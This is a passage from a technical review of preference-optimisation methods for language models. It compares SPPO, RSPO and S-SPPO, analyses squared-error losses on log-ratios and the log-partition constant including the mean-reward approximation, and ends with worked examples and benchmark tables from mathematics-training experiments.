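Tang, Yoon and colleagues (2026) argue in *RSPO* that SPPO over-optimises because nothing limits how far the model moves from the original over many rounds, and a preference model is least reliable on text unlike the original model's. When they extended SPPO to nine rounds, the corrected AlpacaEval score peaked at 29.17 in round three, fell to 22.94 by round eight and ended at 24.47, while average response length grew from 1,802 to 3,402 characters. At SPPO's usual number of prompts per round, the prompt set lasts only three rounds, so the later rounds presumably repeated some prompts, which may account for part of the decline.

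Their remedy, regularised self-play policy optimisation (RSPO), keeps ½ as the baseline and adds to SPPO's loss a penalty for distance from the original model. They don't estimate the average win rate from the sample because an average over so few responses would be noisy, and because ½ is the correct value once the policy has converged. The best penalty for Mistral combined reverse KL, the usual KL divergence, with forward KL, which averages over the original model's responses. Under certain conditions on the penalty and the sampling, the latest policy converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game, so no mixture over rounds is needed.

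| Starting model | SPPO | RSPO |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 28.53 | 35.44 |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.77 | 43.66 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 50.54 | 51.83 |

These are again length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval. The Gemma scores are surprisingly high for a two-billion-parameter model. On Mistral, RSPO scored lower than SPPO after the first round, at 23.16, but overtook it in the second. RSPO's answers also became more varied as measured by self-BLEU, which measures overlap between answers to the same prompt, while SPPO's became slightly less varied. The gain depends on tuning, because reducing the weight on forward KL from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered the third-round score to 32.24.

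The size of the gain is hard to explain given the scale of the loss. Tang and colleagues estimate reverse KL by the squared log-ratio to the original model, with a weight of 0.5. If they kept η at 1000 and the policy had moved 20 nats from the original on some response, the penalty's gradient would have a weight of 20, compared with up to 800 for the self-play term. Either the policy moves much further than that, or a small but persistent penalty is enough to produce the gain.

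### S-SPPO: smaller targets for similar answers

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S-SPPO*, blame the win rates themselves. They found that PairRM often gives extreme probabilities to pairs of answers that mean nearly the same thing. SPPO turns each of these into a large target, so the model learns from differences that may be noise. Their method shrinks the win rate towards ½ according to the similarity S of the two answers, as measured by a small sentence-embedding model:

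½ + (1 − S)·(P − ½).

At a similarity of 0.9, a target of 400 nats becomes 40. The targets for both answers in a pair shrink by the same factor and the preferred answer stays the same, so the game keeps its structure and the convergence theorem still applies. A second term in the loss pushes the model's hidden vectors for the two answers apart so that they stay distinguishable.

After three rounds, S-SPPO scored 30.84 on Mistral and 40.95 on Llama-3-8B, compared with SPPO's 28.53 and 38.77. With a newer version of the AlpacaEval judge, S-SPPO scored 47.46 on Llama and SPPO scored 44.79. Under that judge, shrinking the win rates alone gave 46.16, and separating the hidden vectors alone gave 45.20. These differences are about as large as the sampling error, so it is uncertain which change helped more.

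Chen and colleagues also say that SPPO collapses severely with Llama-3-8B on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult queries. Its score fell from 31.0 to 29.8 over three rounds, while S-SPPO's rose from 30.0 to 31.5. "Collapse" is too strong a word for changes of this size, which could be due to chance.

Still, the diagnosis is plausible. If SPPO's targets work mainly as weights, shrinking them for similar responses changes how much each pair contributes, which should matter more than changing η for all pairs. Pairs of similar responses also caused the most likelihood displacement in the experiments by Razin and colleagues, although they measured similarity differently.

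## What does squared error on log-ratios give up even with the right constant?

Suppose somebody hands us the exact value of log Z(x) for every prompt. Each sampled response then has the right target, and only the use of squared error is on trial. Write e(y) = log π(y|x) − log π*(y|x) for the number of nats by which the model overrates a response. This is also the log-ratio minus its ideal target, so the pointwise loss is

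L = Σ_y μ(y|x) · e(y)²,

where μ is the sampling distribution.

No term can be negative, so L is zero only if the model agrees with π* on every response that μ can produce. If μ can produce every response that π* can, those responses have total probability 1 under π*, so the model must equal π*, regardless of how often μ produces each one. Fawkes and Hartford (2026), in *f-Trajectory Balance*, prove this for a family of losses that includes squared error, and Richemond and colleagues prove a version in which the constant must also be learned.

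The proof assumes that the model can represent the target exactly and that every response has some chance of being sampled. A real model has finitely many weights and is trained on only a handful of responses per prompt, so L stays above zero and some errors remain. Which errors remain depends on the sampling distribution.

### The gradient on the model's own samples

The original objective equals β log Z(x) − β·KL(π ‖ π*), so maximising it means minimising KL(π ‖ π*), which is Σ π(y|x)·e(y). By the product rule, its gradient is

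Σ ∇π(y|x) · e(y) + Σ π(y|x) · ∇log π(y|x).

The second sum is the gradient of the total probability, which is always 1, so the sum is zero. Since ∇π = π·∇log π, the first sum is the average of e(y)·∇log π(y|x) over responses from π. The gradient of e(y)² for one fixed sample is 2·e(y)·∇log π(y|x). The average gradient of the squared loss is therefore 2·∇KL(π ‖ π*) when the samples come from the current policy. Samples from any other distribution weight the responses differently, so their average is generally not the gradient of the KL divergence.

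Wu and colleagues use the same identity to present SPPO as a policy-gradient method, but they omit a factor of two. Let g = r − β·ℓ − b, where b is a baseline that depends only on the prompt. Then ∇(g²) = −2β·g·∇log π, so g·∇log π = −(1/(2β))·∇(g²). The coefficient 1/(2β) is η/2 in their notation, but the paper prints η. A later line, which equates the gradient of KL(π ‖ π*) with the average gradient of the squared error, also needs a factor of ½, though neither error changes the direction of a gradient step.

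The identity also explains why programmers square the log-ratio when they want a KL penalty. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) warns against averaging the plain log-ratio over samples and applying automatic differentiation to the result. That gradient is zero on average because automatic differentiation ignores how the samples depend on the weights. Fawkes and Hartford note that many open-source implementations made this mistake.

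Differentiating the squared loss through the sampling adds a second term, the average of e(y)²·∇log π(y|x), and the sum no longer matches the KL gradient. Tang, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm*, show that the versions with and without this term both have π* as their optimum when the model can represent it. The two versions differ during training, and also when the model cannot represent π*.

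Training on a fixed set of responses sampled from the reference policy starts on-policy, because the model is initially identical to that policy. The first step therefore follows the KL gradient, but as training changes the model, its distribution differs more and more from the one the responses were sampled from. SPPO limits this mismatch by drawing new samples each round.

### A policy that cannot reach the target

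The three-response example with β = 0.5 shows the size of the effect when the policy is restricted. A's probability p can vary freely, but the probabilities of B and C must stay in the ratio 3:5, as in the reference policy. This rules out the optimal policy, (0.529, 0.292, 0.179), which gives B a higher probability than C.

For the KL objective, B and C now act as a single response with an average reward of 0.1875. The best odds for A are

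p/(1 − p) = (0.2/0.8) · exp((1 − 0.1875)/0.5) = 1.27,

which gives p = 0.559. With samples from the reference policy, the squared loss is

0.2·(log(p/0.2) − 0.973)² + 0.3·(log((1−p)/0.8) + 0.027)² + 0.5·(log((1−p)/0.8) + 1.027)²,

and it is smallest at p = 0.577. The table repeats the calculation for other sampling distributions. The value is the average reward minus the KL penalty, and the best possible value without the restriction is 0.514.

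| Measure of fit | Samples from | A's probability | Average reward | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(π ‖ π*) | – | 0.559 | 0.642 | 0.486 |
| Squared error | the current policy, redrawn at every step | 0.559 | 0.642 | 0.486 |
| Squared error | the reference policy | 0.577 | 0.656 | 0.485 |
| Squared error | A, B, C at (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.529 | 0.617 | 0.485 |
| Squared error | the optimal policy π* | 0.500 | 0.594 | 0.482 |
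| Squared error | C only | 0.714 | 0.767 | 0.461 |
| Squared error | B only | 0.221 | 0.367 | 0.367 |
| KL(π* ‖ π) | – | 0.529 | 0.617 | 0.485 |

B and C share one log-ratio, so a single value has to serve both their targets. At the KL optimum, the policy's log-ratios are 0.056 nats too high for A and, on average, for B and C. Reference samples contain few As, so errors on A add little to the squared loss. Minimising that loss therefore gives a larger error on A, 0.086 nats, and a smaller one on B and C, 0.016 nats. When 80 per cent of the data are As, the log-ratio for A matches its target almost exactly.

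With reasonable data mixtures, squared error gives up only about 0.001 in value. It gives up much more with lopsided data, and changing the mixture alone could put A's probability anywhere between 0.221 and 0.714. Sampling from a good policy doesn't prevent this, since data from the optimal policy π* give a worse fit here than data from the reference policy.

Differentiating through the sampling would move the on-policy answer from 0.559 to 0.587.

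Pairwise losses depend on the data in a similar way. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* shows that DPO picks the closest representable reward function, with closeness weighted by how often each pair occurs. In its example, three responses have rewards 2, 3 and 1, and the policy gives them probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Training starts at θ = 0, where the average reward is 2. If nearly all comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO raises θ to make the first more likely relative to the third, which also lowers the probability of the second, the best response. At β = 5, DPO ends at θ = 0.2 with an average reward of 1.940, below the starting value. The policy that maximises the KL objective has θ = −0.111 and an average reward of 2.039.

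On the same lopsided data, squared error with the right constant does better than a loss that doesn't use it. Sampling only the first and third responses, in equal numbers, gives θ = −0.015 and an average reward of 2.005. The constant contains information about the response that the data omit. The first response's reward is slightly below β log Z, so its probability should fall a little.

*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that when the policy class excludes π*, each objective has its own substitute target, which need not be the policy in the class closest to π*. Guaranteeing closeness would require an extra assumption about how fast the objective worsens with distance.

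### What the loss does not count

L weights each response by its frequency in the data, regardless of its reward. Suppose the reference policy generates an outstanding answer once in a million draws, and π* gives that answer a probability of one half. If the data are sampled from the reference policy, an error of 700 nats on that answer adds about as much to L as an error of 1 nat on responses that make up half the data. A dataset of 60,000 responses would probably not contain the answer, and errors on responses outside the data add nothing to L.

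The right constant indirectly constrains responses missing from the data, because the probabilities must sum to 1. If all the other answers are equally good, each has a target of −0.69, so minimising the loss halves their probability but doesn't determine where the other half goes. When the data contain only A and C, DPO leaves B's probability open, but with Z known the targets for A and C leave exactly 0.292 for B. If B were split into two responses, only their total would be fixed. With a real prompt, the sampled responses have a negligible share of the probability, so the constraint on the total barely restricts the rest.

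Squared error also does not depend on the direction of a mistake. Overrating C, the worst answer, by 1 nat adds the same amount to the loss as underrating it by 1 nat, but the model then produces C with probability 0.487 rather than 0.066. The loss does not directly optimise the average reward or the gap in value. In the table, sampling only C gives the highest average reward, 0.767, but the second-lowest value, because the policy moves too far from the reference.

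A small L does guarantee a small KL divergence if the data cover the model's responses well. Let C_max be the largest value of π(y|x)/μ(y|x). The average of e(y) over the model's responses is at most its root mean square, and moving that mean square from π to μ costs at most a factor of C_max, so

KL(π ‖ π*) ≤ √(C_max · L).

For the policy with A at 0.577, the bound is 0.74 and the true divergence is 0.056. The bound is far looser for a language model, because C_max is at least e^20, or 485 million, once training on reference samples has raised a single response's log-probability by 20 nats.

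This fits the summarisation runs by Tang and colleagues, in which the squared penalty on the dataset stopped tracking the KL divergence at small β. They also describe the KL divergence as an order of magnitude more variable than the squared penalty, but both ranges they quote span a factor of 100.

### Weighted maximum likelihood

There is an older way to fit π* from samples, which is to minimise the divergence in the other direction, KL(π* ‖ π). Only one part of it depends on the model, the average of −log π(y|x) over responses from π*. Written with samples from the reference policy, this is

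−(1/Z(x)) · E[exp(r(x,y)/β) · log π(y|x)].

In ordinary supervised training with each response weighted by exp(r/β), Z scales the whole loss for a prompt. Getting Z wrong or leaving it out therefore changes the prompt's weight, but not which policy is best for it. Without Z, if every response to one prompt has a reward 2 points higher than its counterpart for another, the first prompt gets e^4, or about 55, times the weight at β = 0.5, although the two have the same optimal log-ratios. This difference matters only when prompts compete for the model's capacity.

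Like squared error, weighted maximum likelihood needs samples that cover π*. If the samples come from μ instead of the reference policy, each weight must also be multiplied by π_ref(y|x)/μ(y|x). Otherwise, training moves the model toward a policy proportional to μ·exp(r/β).

*Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024) compares the gradients of maximum likelihood and the squared loss on samples from the target distribution. Maximum likelihood raises the probability of every sampled response, and other responses become less likely only because the probabilities must add up to one. The squared loss lowers a sampled response's probability if it is already too high. The two losses can therefore produce different policies even on samples from π*. In the restricted example, maximum likelihood gives A its optimal probability of 0.529, while squared error gives it 0.500.

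In theory, weighted maximum likelihood handles the outstanding one-in-a-million answer correctly, because that answer has half of the total weight. In practice, the weights reintroduce the difficulty of estimating Z. With many possible responses, the best answer in each sample would dominate the gradient, and the model would learn almost nothing from the others. With squared error, the model also learns from bad answers, because each has its own target.

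Fawkes and Hartford show that there are more options than these two. Any suitable convex loss on e has the same on-policy gradient as some divergence between π and π*. Half the squared error corresponds to KL(π ‖ π*), and the loss exp(−e(y)) + e(y) − 1 corresponds to KL(π* ‖ π). The second loss is 16.1 for a response that the model underrates by 3 nats and 2.0 for one that it overrates by 3 nats, while half the squared error is 4.5 for both. On a synthetic grid with four separate high-reward regions, the policy trained with the second loss found all four, and did so sooner than with squared error.

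### Offline and online training compared

If the squared loss is right only on the model's own samples, fresh samples should help. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect a large benefit, although it studies DPO. It assumes Bradley–Terry preferences and a policy whose log-probabilities are linear in a set of features. C measures how poorly the starting policy covers the target, and can grow exponentially with the distance between them. Any method that learns only from comparisons of the starting policy's responses needs on the order of C/ε² comparisons to reach an error of ε. On-policy DPO needs about C·log(1/ε), because each round moves the policy closer to the target and makes the next round's samples more informative. At ε = 0.01, ignoring constant factors, on-policy DPO needs 4.6·C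 comparisons and the other methods need 10,000·C.

The logarithmic rate cannot hold for arbitrarily small errors ε, because noisy labels alone require about 1/ε² comparisons, however good the sampling is. It presumably applies while poor coverage is the bottleneck. Exact rewards would also remove the label noise, and Kim and colleagues prove faster rates for methods that fit reward differences. In their experiments, on-policy DPO beat the off-policy version and improved steadily from round to round.

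Tang, Cohen and colleagues tested squared error more directly. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on MATH, a set of competition problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and four samples per prompt. Their loss, AGRO, subtracts the average error over a prompt's responses, so it doesn't need Z. On the model's own samples, AGRO without differentiating through the sampling performed like an ordinary KL-regularised policy gradient, as the identity predicts, and both gained about 4 per cent on the test set. Differentiating through the sampling raised AGRO's gain to 7 per cent, but that lead is tentative because each method had only two runs.

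They then trained on a fixed dataset containing only responses from the reference policy. AGRO reached a higher peak than the policy gradient with a KL penalty, whose optimum is no longer π* when the samples are off-policy. Without any penalty, performance collapsed after several passes over the data, which did not happen on-policy. In a third test, the model trained on a random mixture of half new responses and half old ones from a buffer. It improved more slowly than with new responses alone, but scored equally well at the same KL divergence from the reference policy. Moderately stale data therefore seem to slow training more than they reduce quality. Tang, Cohen and colleagues concede that training can still become unstable when the samples are very far off-policy.

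Fawkes and Hartford tested a longer delay, training models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems with samples 50 steps old. Their losses needed no clipping or importance weights, while a PPO variant tuned for stale data gave inconsistent results across models. The losses differed in how they traded reward against variety of answers, much as one would expect from their divergences.

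Fresh samples from the model don't help it learn answers that it never writes. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) makes this point about online preference training, which it describes as reshaping what the model already produces more than widening the range of its answers. An answer with a one-in-a-million chance under the reference policy is just as rare in the first on-policy batch. It becomes common only if the model first learns from similar answers.

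## When does a wrong constant change the trained policy?

In practice nobody hands over log Z(x). A method that fits single responses has to put some other number b(x) in its place, so its loss is the average of

(ℓ(y) − r(x,y)/β + b(x))².

Whether an error in b matters depends mostly on where the responses come from.

### On the model's own samples

For one fixed response, the part of the gradient that contains b is 2·b(x)·∇log π(y|x). Its average over responses from the current policy is

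2·b(x) · Σ π(y|x)·∇log π(y|x) = 2·b(x) · ∇Σ π(y|x) = 0,

because the probabilities always add up to 1. Any number will do for b, as long as it depends only on the prompt.

This is why PPO and other policy-gradient methods never need Z. They follow the average of (r − β·ℓ)·∇log π, and subtracting β log Z from the reward would not change that average. Most of them do subtract a baseline to reduce noise. In the three-response example at β = 0.5, one sampled response at the start of training changes A's score (the number that the softmax turns into A's probability) by 0.26 on average for every b, leaving out the factor of 2. The standard deviation of this step is 0.68 with b = 0, 0.40 with b = 0.7, 0.27 with the true log Z of 1.027, and 39 with b = 100. A bad baseline can therefore make training very slow by adding noise, even though it doesn't change the average step.

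Many programs use the average reward of a group of K responses as the baseline, and the group includes the response being scored. This slightly breaks the rule that the baseline must not depend on that response, but it only multiplies the expected policy gradient by 1 − 1/K.

### On other samples

If the responses come from another distribution μ, the average of ∇log π is −∇KL(μ ‖ π), which is generally not zero. PPO takes several steps on each batch, so it corrects for this by weighting each response by π(y|x)/μ(y|x). The correction is exact until PPO clips the weights. Squared losses on log-ratios usually have no such weights, so an error in b biases their gradient.

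The bias has a simple form when the samples come from the reference policy. An average square is a variance plus a squared mean, and the mean of ℓ over reference samples is −KL(π_ref ‖ π). Writing r̄ for the average reward under the reference policy, the loss is therefore

Var(ℓ − r/β) + (b − r̄/β − KL(π_ref ‖ π))².

The constant b appears only in the squared term, not in the variance. The variance equals half of REBEL's pairwise loss, measured in nats and averaged over independent pairs. The squared term is smallest when the policy's distance from the reference, KL(π_ref ‖ π), equals b − r̄/β. Setting b to the true log Z gives the right distance, KL(π_ref ‖ π*), because log Z = r̄/β + KL(π_ref ‖ π*). In the example, log Z = 0.7 + 0.327 = 1.027.

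A constant that is too low pushes the model to raise the probability of the responses in the data, good and bad alike, and one that is too high pushes it to lower them. The table shows the best fit in the example for four constants when the responses are sampled from the reference policy.

| b | A | B | C | A's log-ratio minus C's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.357 | 0.336 | 0.307 | 1.07 |
| 0.7 | 0.453 | 0.322 | 0.225 | 1.61 |
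| 1.027 (log Z) | 0.529 | 0.292 | 0.179 | 2.00 |
| 1.5 | 0.671 | 0.211 | 0.117 | 2.66 |

In the row for 0.7, the mean reward divided by β replaces log Z. The targets become 1.3, 0.3 and −0.7, which imply probabilities that add up to 1.387, so no policy can meet them all. The policy that fits them best raises B's probability from 0.300 to 0.322, although the optimal policy lowers it. Its value on the original objective is 0.507, only slightly below the best possible 0.514.

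In this example, a constant that is too low acts like a larger β, and one that is too high acts like a smaller β. In a language model, a high constant is riskier because it lowers the targets of all the sampled responses, and the probability they lose can go to text that nobody has sampled or scored.

Neither mistake affects the first step on a fresh batch, because π and μ are still identical. The bias builds up over further steps on the same responses.

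### A bound on the error

Richemond and colleagues analyse what happens when a fixed guess V(x) takes the place of β log Z(x) and the data come from any distribution μ. Let π_V be the policy that minimises the loss with this guess. At the minimum, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot reduce the loss. That gives one condition for every response:

β·ℓ(y) = r(x,y) − V(x) − (π_V(y|x)/μ(y|x)) · (V^π(x) − V(x)).

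Here V^π(x) is the average of r − β·ℓ over the data, which is the constant that would fit the trained policy best. The last term is the distortion, which is largest for responses that the trained policy produces much more often than they appear in the data.

From this condition they derive a limit on the error in any response's log-probability:

|log π_V(y|x) − log π*(y|x)| ≤ (2/β) · max |(V^π(x) − V(x)) · (1 − π_V/μ)|,

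where the maximum is over responses. In the example with the mean reward as the guess, V is 0.35 and V^π is 0.457. The largest value of |1 − π_V/μ| is 1.263, for A, so the bound is 0.54 nats. The actual errors are −0.16 for A, 0.10 for B and 0.23 for C.

The bound is zero if the guess matches V^π or if the trained policy equals the data distribution. Its numerical value is less useful for a real model. Nobody can calculate it before training because it depends on the trained policy, and the ratio π_V/μ can be very large for a response that has gained a lot of probability. The proof also assumes that each response's probability can vary freely, which is not true in a model whose responses share weights.

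### Rewards without a fixed zero

A fixed constant has another weakness, which comes from the reward model. Training on comparisons uses only differences between rewards for the same prompt, so it leaves an additive offset for each prompt undetermined. The network's architecture and training determine that offset more or less by accident.

The offset has no effect on pairwise losses, or on a pointwise loss that uses the true log Z or the prompt's mean reward, but it does change the result when the constant is fixed. Adding 1 to all three rewards in the example raises log Z from 1.027 to 3.027. If the method keeps using 1.027, its constant is 2 nats too low and the best fit is (0.300, 0.329, 0.371), even though people's preferences haven't changed. A loses most of the probability it should have gained. SPPO also fixes its constant, but avoids this particular problem because it uses win rates,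 which average ½ for every prompt.

Richemond and colleagues ran the only direct test of a shared constant. They trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model for 10,000 steps on UltraFeedback, with rewards scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the whole dataset rather than for each prompt. With one learned value for each batch, the model beat its starting point in 72.1 per cent of comparisons. With separate values within the batch, it beat its starting point in 76.6 per cent and the single-value model in 54.9 per cent. When the policy and the value shared one network, the win rates fell to 57.6 per cent with a single value and 55.5 per cent with separate values, so sharing the network did more harm than sharing the constant.

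### The mean-reward approximation

Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K1.5 and K2 language models with a squared loss on single responses that uses the mean reward in place of β log Z. The reference policy is the model from the previous round, which also generates the responses. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traces this kind of loss to K1.5 and cites the K1.5 report for both the mean reward and a version that estimates Z from samples.

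When β is large, r̄/β approximates log Z well, and the difference between them is roughly the variance of the reward divided by 2β². In the example, the true difference is 0.327 nats at β = 0.5 and about 0.003 at β = 5. But at β = 0.05 it is 11.4 nats, and training on problems with right and wrong answers often uses values of β that small.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, work out which policy the mean-reward loss leads to. Write Δ(y) for the response's reward minus the mean. With samples from the reference policy, the condition for the minimum becomes

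ℓ(y) = Δ(y)/β − k·e^(ℓ(y)),

where k is a single number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is Richemond and colleagues' condition with μ equal to π_ref. The factor e^(ℓ(y)) is the ratio of the response's new probability to its old one, so the unknown log-ratio appears on both sides. Solving for it takes the Lambert W function, which returns the number w for which w·e^w equals a given value:

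ℓ(y) = Δ(y)/β − W(k·e^(Δ(y)/β)).

In the example, k is 0.214. The W term subtracts 0.483 nats from A's target, 0.229 from B's and 0.096 from C's, whereas the correct normalisation would subtract 0.327 from each. The mean-reward loss therefore sets targets too low for the best responses and too high for the worst.

### A hidden χ² penalty

Xu and colleagues prove that the same policy maximises a different objective:

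E[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref) − (k·β/2)·χ²(π ‖ π_ref).

The χ² divergence is the average, over reference samples, of (π/π_ref − 1)². It grows with the square of the probability ratio, so it penalises a large increase in one response's probability much more than the KL divergence does. In the example its weight is 0.053. The policy with A at 0.453 scores 0.482 on this objective, compared with 0.474 for the KL-optimal policy.

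The weight of this extra penalty is not chosen by anyone, because k depends on the rewards and on β. Suppose rewards are 0 or 1 and the current policy is correct with probability p. As β goes to zero, the weight approaches p(1 − p)/2. Some regularisation therefore remains even when a practitioner sets β close to zero to remove it.

Xu and colleagues describe the effect as strongest when the mean reward is low. The weight, p(1 − p)/2, is small there. But moving all the probability to correct answers multiplies their probability by 1/p, which makes the χ² divergence (1 − p)/p. The penalty for that move is the weight times the divergence, (1 − p)²/2, which is close to ½ when correct answers are rare and close to zero when they are common.

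For small β, the two constants give very different updates. The exact log Z multiplies the probability of a wrong answer by about e^(−1/β)/p, and the mean reward multiplies it by about e^(−p/β). Correct answers approach a ratio of 1/p in both cases, but more slowly with the mean reward. At β = 0.05 and p = 0.1, solving the equations exactly shows that the true log Z would take the model to practically 100 per cent correct in one round, while the mean reward takes it to 90 per cent. From p = 0.01, the mean reward takes it only to 38 per cent. (The formula e^(−p/β) is accurate only when β is much smaller than p, which is not so in the last case.)

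χ² preference optimisation (χPO), a method from 2024, already combined KL and χ² penalties to stop a model from exploiting errors in a fixed set of comparisons. At the optimum under this mixture, β·ℓ(y) plus a multiple of e^(ℓ(y)) equals the reward plus an unknown constant that depends only on the prompt. Subtracting the equations for two responses removes that constant, as in DPO. Xu and colleagues interpret the mean-reward loss as an online relative of χPO, with a χ² weight that adapts to the rewards.

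The general bounds for χPO can also exaggerate the difference between the mixed penalty and KL alone. With rewards between 0 and 1, they limit the probability ratio to roughly 1 + 1/β under the mixed penalty and e^(1/β) under KL alone. At β = 0.05, these limits are about 21 and 485 million. But the KL bound ignores the normalising constant. With right-or-wrong rewards, neither penalty can raise a correct answer's ratio above 1/p, and the penalties differ only in how quickly the ratio approaches that limit.

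### What repeated rounds change

A wrong constant does more lasting damage when the reference policy stays fixed, because DRO then converges to a policy other than π*. In Kimi's method, the reference policy is updated to the latest model after each round, and in the idealised case every round shifts probability towards the highest-reward responses until only those are left. The wrong constant slows this shift but doesn't change the final result. In the example at β = 0.5, the probability of A after two rounds is 0.801 with the true log Z and 0.714 with the mean reward.

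Huang and colleagues turn this into a convergence guarantee. They study policies whose scores are linear in a fixed set of features, which models training only the last layer of a network. They start from the observation that ordinary policy gradients can drive the best response's probability close to zero while the average reward rises. A KL penalty towards a fixed starting model does not prevent this, but frequently resetting the reference policy does, because the policy can then stay close to its reference in each round without limiting how far it moves in total.

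The mean-reward loss splits in the same way into a variance and a squared KL divergence. The squared KL divergence keeps the policy closer to the reference than it should be, so even a perfect fit misses the round's target. Raising β shrinks this error but requires more rounds. Estimating log Z avoids the need for a large β but requires many more responses per prompt. If ε is the acceptable shortfall in average reward, the guarantees grow as follows, ignoring constants, logarithms and the quality of the starting model.

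| Constant | Gradient steps | Samples | Extra responses per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 1/ε^3.5 | 1/ε^3.5 | 1 is enough |
| Estimated log Z | 1/ε³ | 1/ε⁴ | about 1/ε |

At ε = 0.01, the mean reward needs ten times as many gradient steps but only a tenth as many samples. With language models, generating samples usually takes more compute than the gradient steps, which favours the mean. The mean-reward loss is also convex in this linear setting, so gradient descent cannot get stuck at a poor local minimum. The loss with the true log Z is convex only near the reference policy.

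These are upper bounds on what each method needs, so either may need less. For the mean reward, they also assume a large β, where the mean is already close to the correct constant. They are therefore of little use for runs at β = 0.01.

### Why a wrong constant can be safer than an estimate

At small β, the argument for using the mean reward is that a few samples estimate log Z badly. Suppose a model solves a problem 1 per cent of the time, β is 0.05, and rewards are 0 or 1. The true log Z is 15.4. A method that generates 16 responses can estimate log Z for each one from the other 15. With probability 0.86, none of those 15 is correct, and the estimate is 0. If exactly one is correct, the estimate is 17.3. The true mean reward divided by β is 0.2, and its estimates in the same two cases are 0 and 1.3. This quantity approximates log Z poorly, but its estimates vary far less from one group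 of responses to the next.

Xu and colleagues generalise this example. When the number of samples n is well below 1/p, their bound on the squared error in the estimated-Z targets can be as large as 1/β², or 400 square nats at β = 0.05. The corresponding bound for the mean reward is smaller, but both bounds cover only sampling error, because each version is measured against its own ideal policy. The mean reward's permanent bias appears separately, as slower improvement per round.

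The mean reward's advantage disappears with enough samples. Once n is above about 1/p, the error from estimating log Z stays bounded as β shrinks, while the bound for the mean reward still contains a term of order p²/β². Xu and colleagues suggest adjusting β to each prompt's success rate but leave this for later work. Their theory compares upper bounds, so it doesn't establish which method has the larger error in a given case. In their simulations at β = 0.05, with success rates from 1 to 20 per cent, the estimated constant gave much larger errors when both n and p were small.

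### The mathematics experiments

Xu and colleagues tested the method by training Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base on DAPO-Math-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. The second is a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only part of its network for each token. A correct answer earned +1 and a wrong one −1. In each round, they generated 16 responses to each of 512 prompts, then took 16 gradient steps on them, so the last steps used responses from a slightly outdated version of the model.

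The main comparison was with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a PPO variant that subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. GSPO is a version of GRPO that weights and clips whole responses instead of single tokens. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), averaged over 32 attempts at each problem.

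| Model | Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | GRPO | 17.08 | 10.52 | 13.80 |
| 7B | GSPO | 15.52 | 11.98 | 13.75 |
| 7B | On-policy gradient | 18.65 | 18.33 | 18.49 |
| 7B | Mean reward, β = 0.005 | 19.69 | 19.48 | 19.58 |
| 7B | Mean reward, β = 0.01 | 17.60 | 17.50 | 17.55 |
| 7B | Mean reward, β = 0.02 | 22.50 | 16.67 | 19.58 |
| 30B | GRPO | 36.56 | 27.92 | 32.24 |
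| 30B | GSPO | 53.33 | 34.58 | 43.96 |
| 30B | Mean reward, β = 0.01 | 50.00 | 35.10 | 42.55 |
| 30B | Mean reward, β = 0.1 | 50.83 | 37.19 | 44.01 |

The mean-reward loss beat GRPO by 4 to 6 points on the smaller model and by 10 to 12 on the larger one, but only equalled GSPO on the 30B model. Its lead over the on-policy gradient is not convincing, because the middle value of β scored 2 points below the values on either side, which looks like noise. Its speed advantage was clearer, because generating a large batch at once and reusing it for 16 steps cut the time per token to between a fifth and a quarter of the on-policy gradient's.

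None of these competing methods isolates the effect of the constant, since they also differ in clipping, weighting and reward scaling. The version that estimates log Z does, because its loss is otherwise identical. Xu and colleagues report only its training curves for the 7B model, not final scores. Training was highly unstable and could collapse even at a much larger β, while the mean-reward runs stayed steady. The recorded probability ratios also fit the theory. The largest falls in probability were smaller with the mean reward, and they grew as the model became more accurate.

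Estimation error may be only part of the explanation. Suppose 4 of 16 responses are correct, β = 0.01, and we set each response's constant using the other 15. The targets, in nats, are then as follows.

| | Correct response | Wrong response |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | +160 | −53 |
| Estimated log Z | +1.6 | −199 |
| True log Z, if p = 0.25 | +1.4 | −199 |

No response's log-probability will move by 199 nats in one round, so the targets work mainly as weights, as they seem to in SPPO. With the mean reward, the upward and downward weights in the group sum to zero. With either version of log Z, training pushes the 12 wrong responses down hard and barely pushes the 4 correct ones up. This would be harmless on average if every step used fresh samples, but over 16 steps on the same batch it pushes the model away from whatever it recently wrote. If this reading is right, training could be unstable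 at such a small β even with a perfect estimate of log Z, though nobody seems to have tested this.

Xu and colleagues' code may add to the problem because it divides each response's squared error by the response's length. The average of ∇log π(y|x)/|y| over the model's own samples is the gradient of the average of 1/|y|, which is not zero. The constant therefore affects training even on-policy, and a higher constant favours longer responses. Since β log Z is at least as high as the mean reward, the estimated-Z version favours them more strongly.

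According to Huang and colleagues, two training methods from 2026, OAPL and KARL, use the same kind of loss as Kimi but estimate log Z from samples. Two more, A*-PO and SPO, keep a fixed reference policy in the log-ratio, so they lack the frequent resets that make an error in the constant less harmful.

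## Can the constant be learned or computed exactly?

A method that works on single responses can avoid guessing β log Z(x) by fitting it to several responses to the same prompt, training a second network to predict it, or changing the rewards so that the constant has an exact formula.

### Fitting the constant to the data

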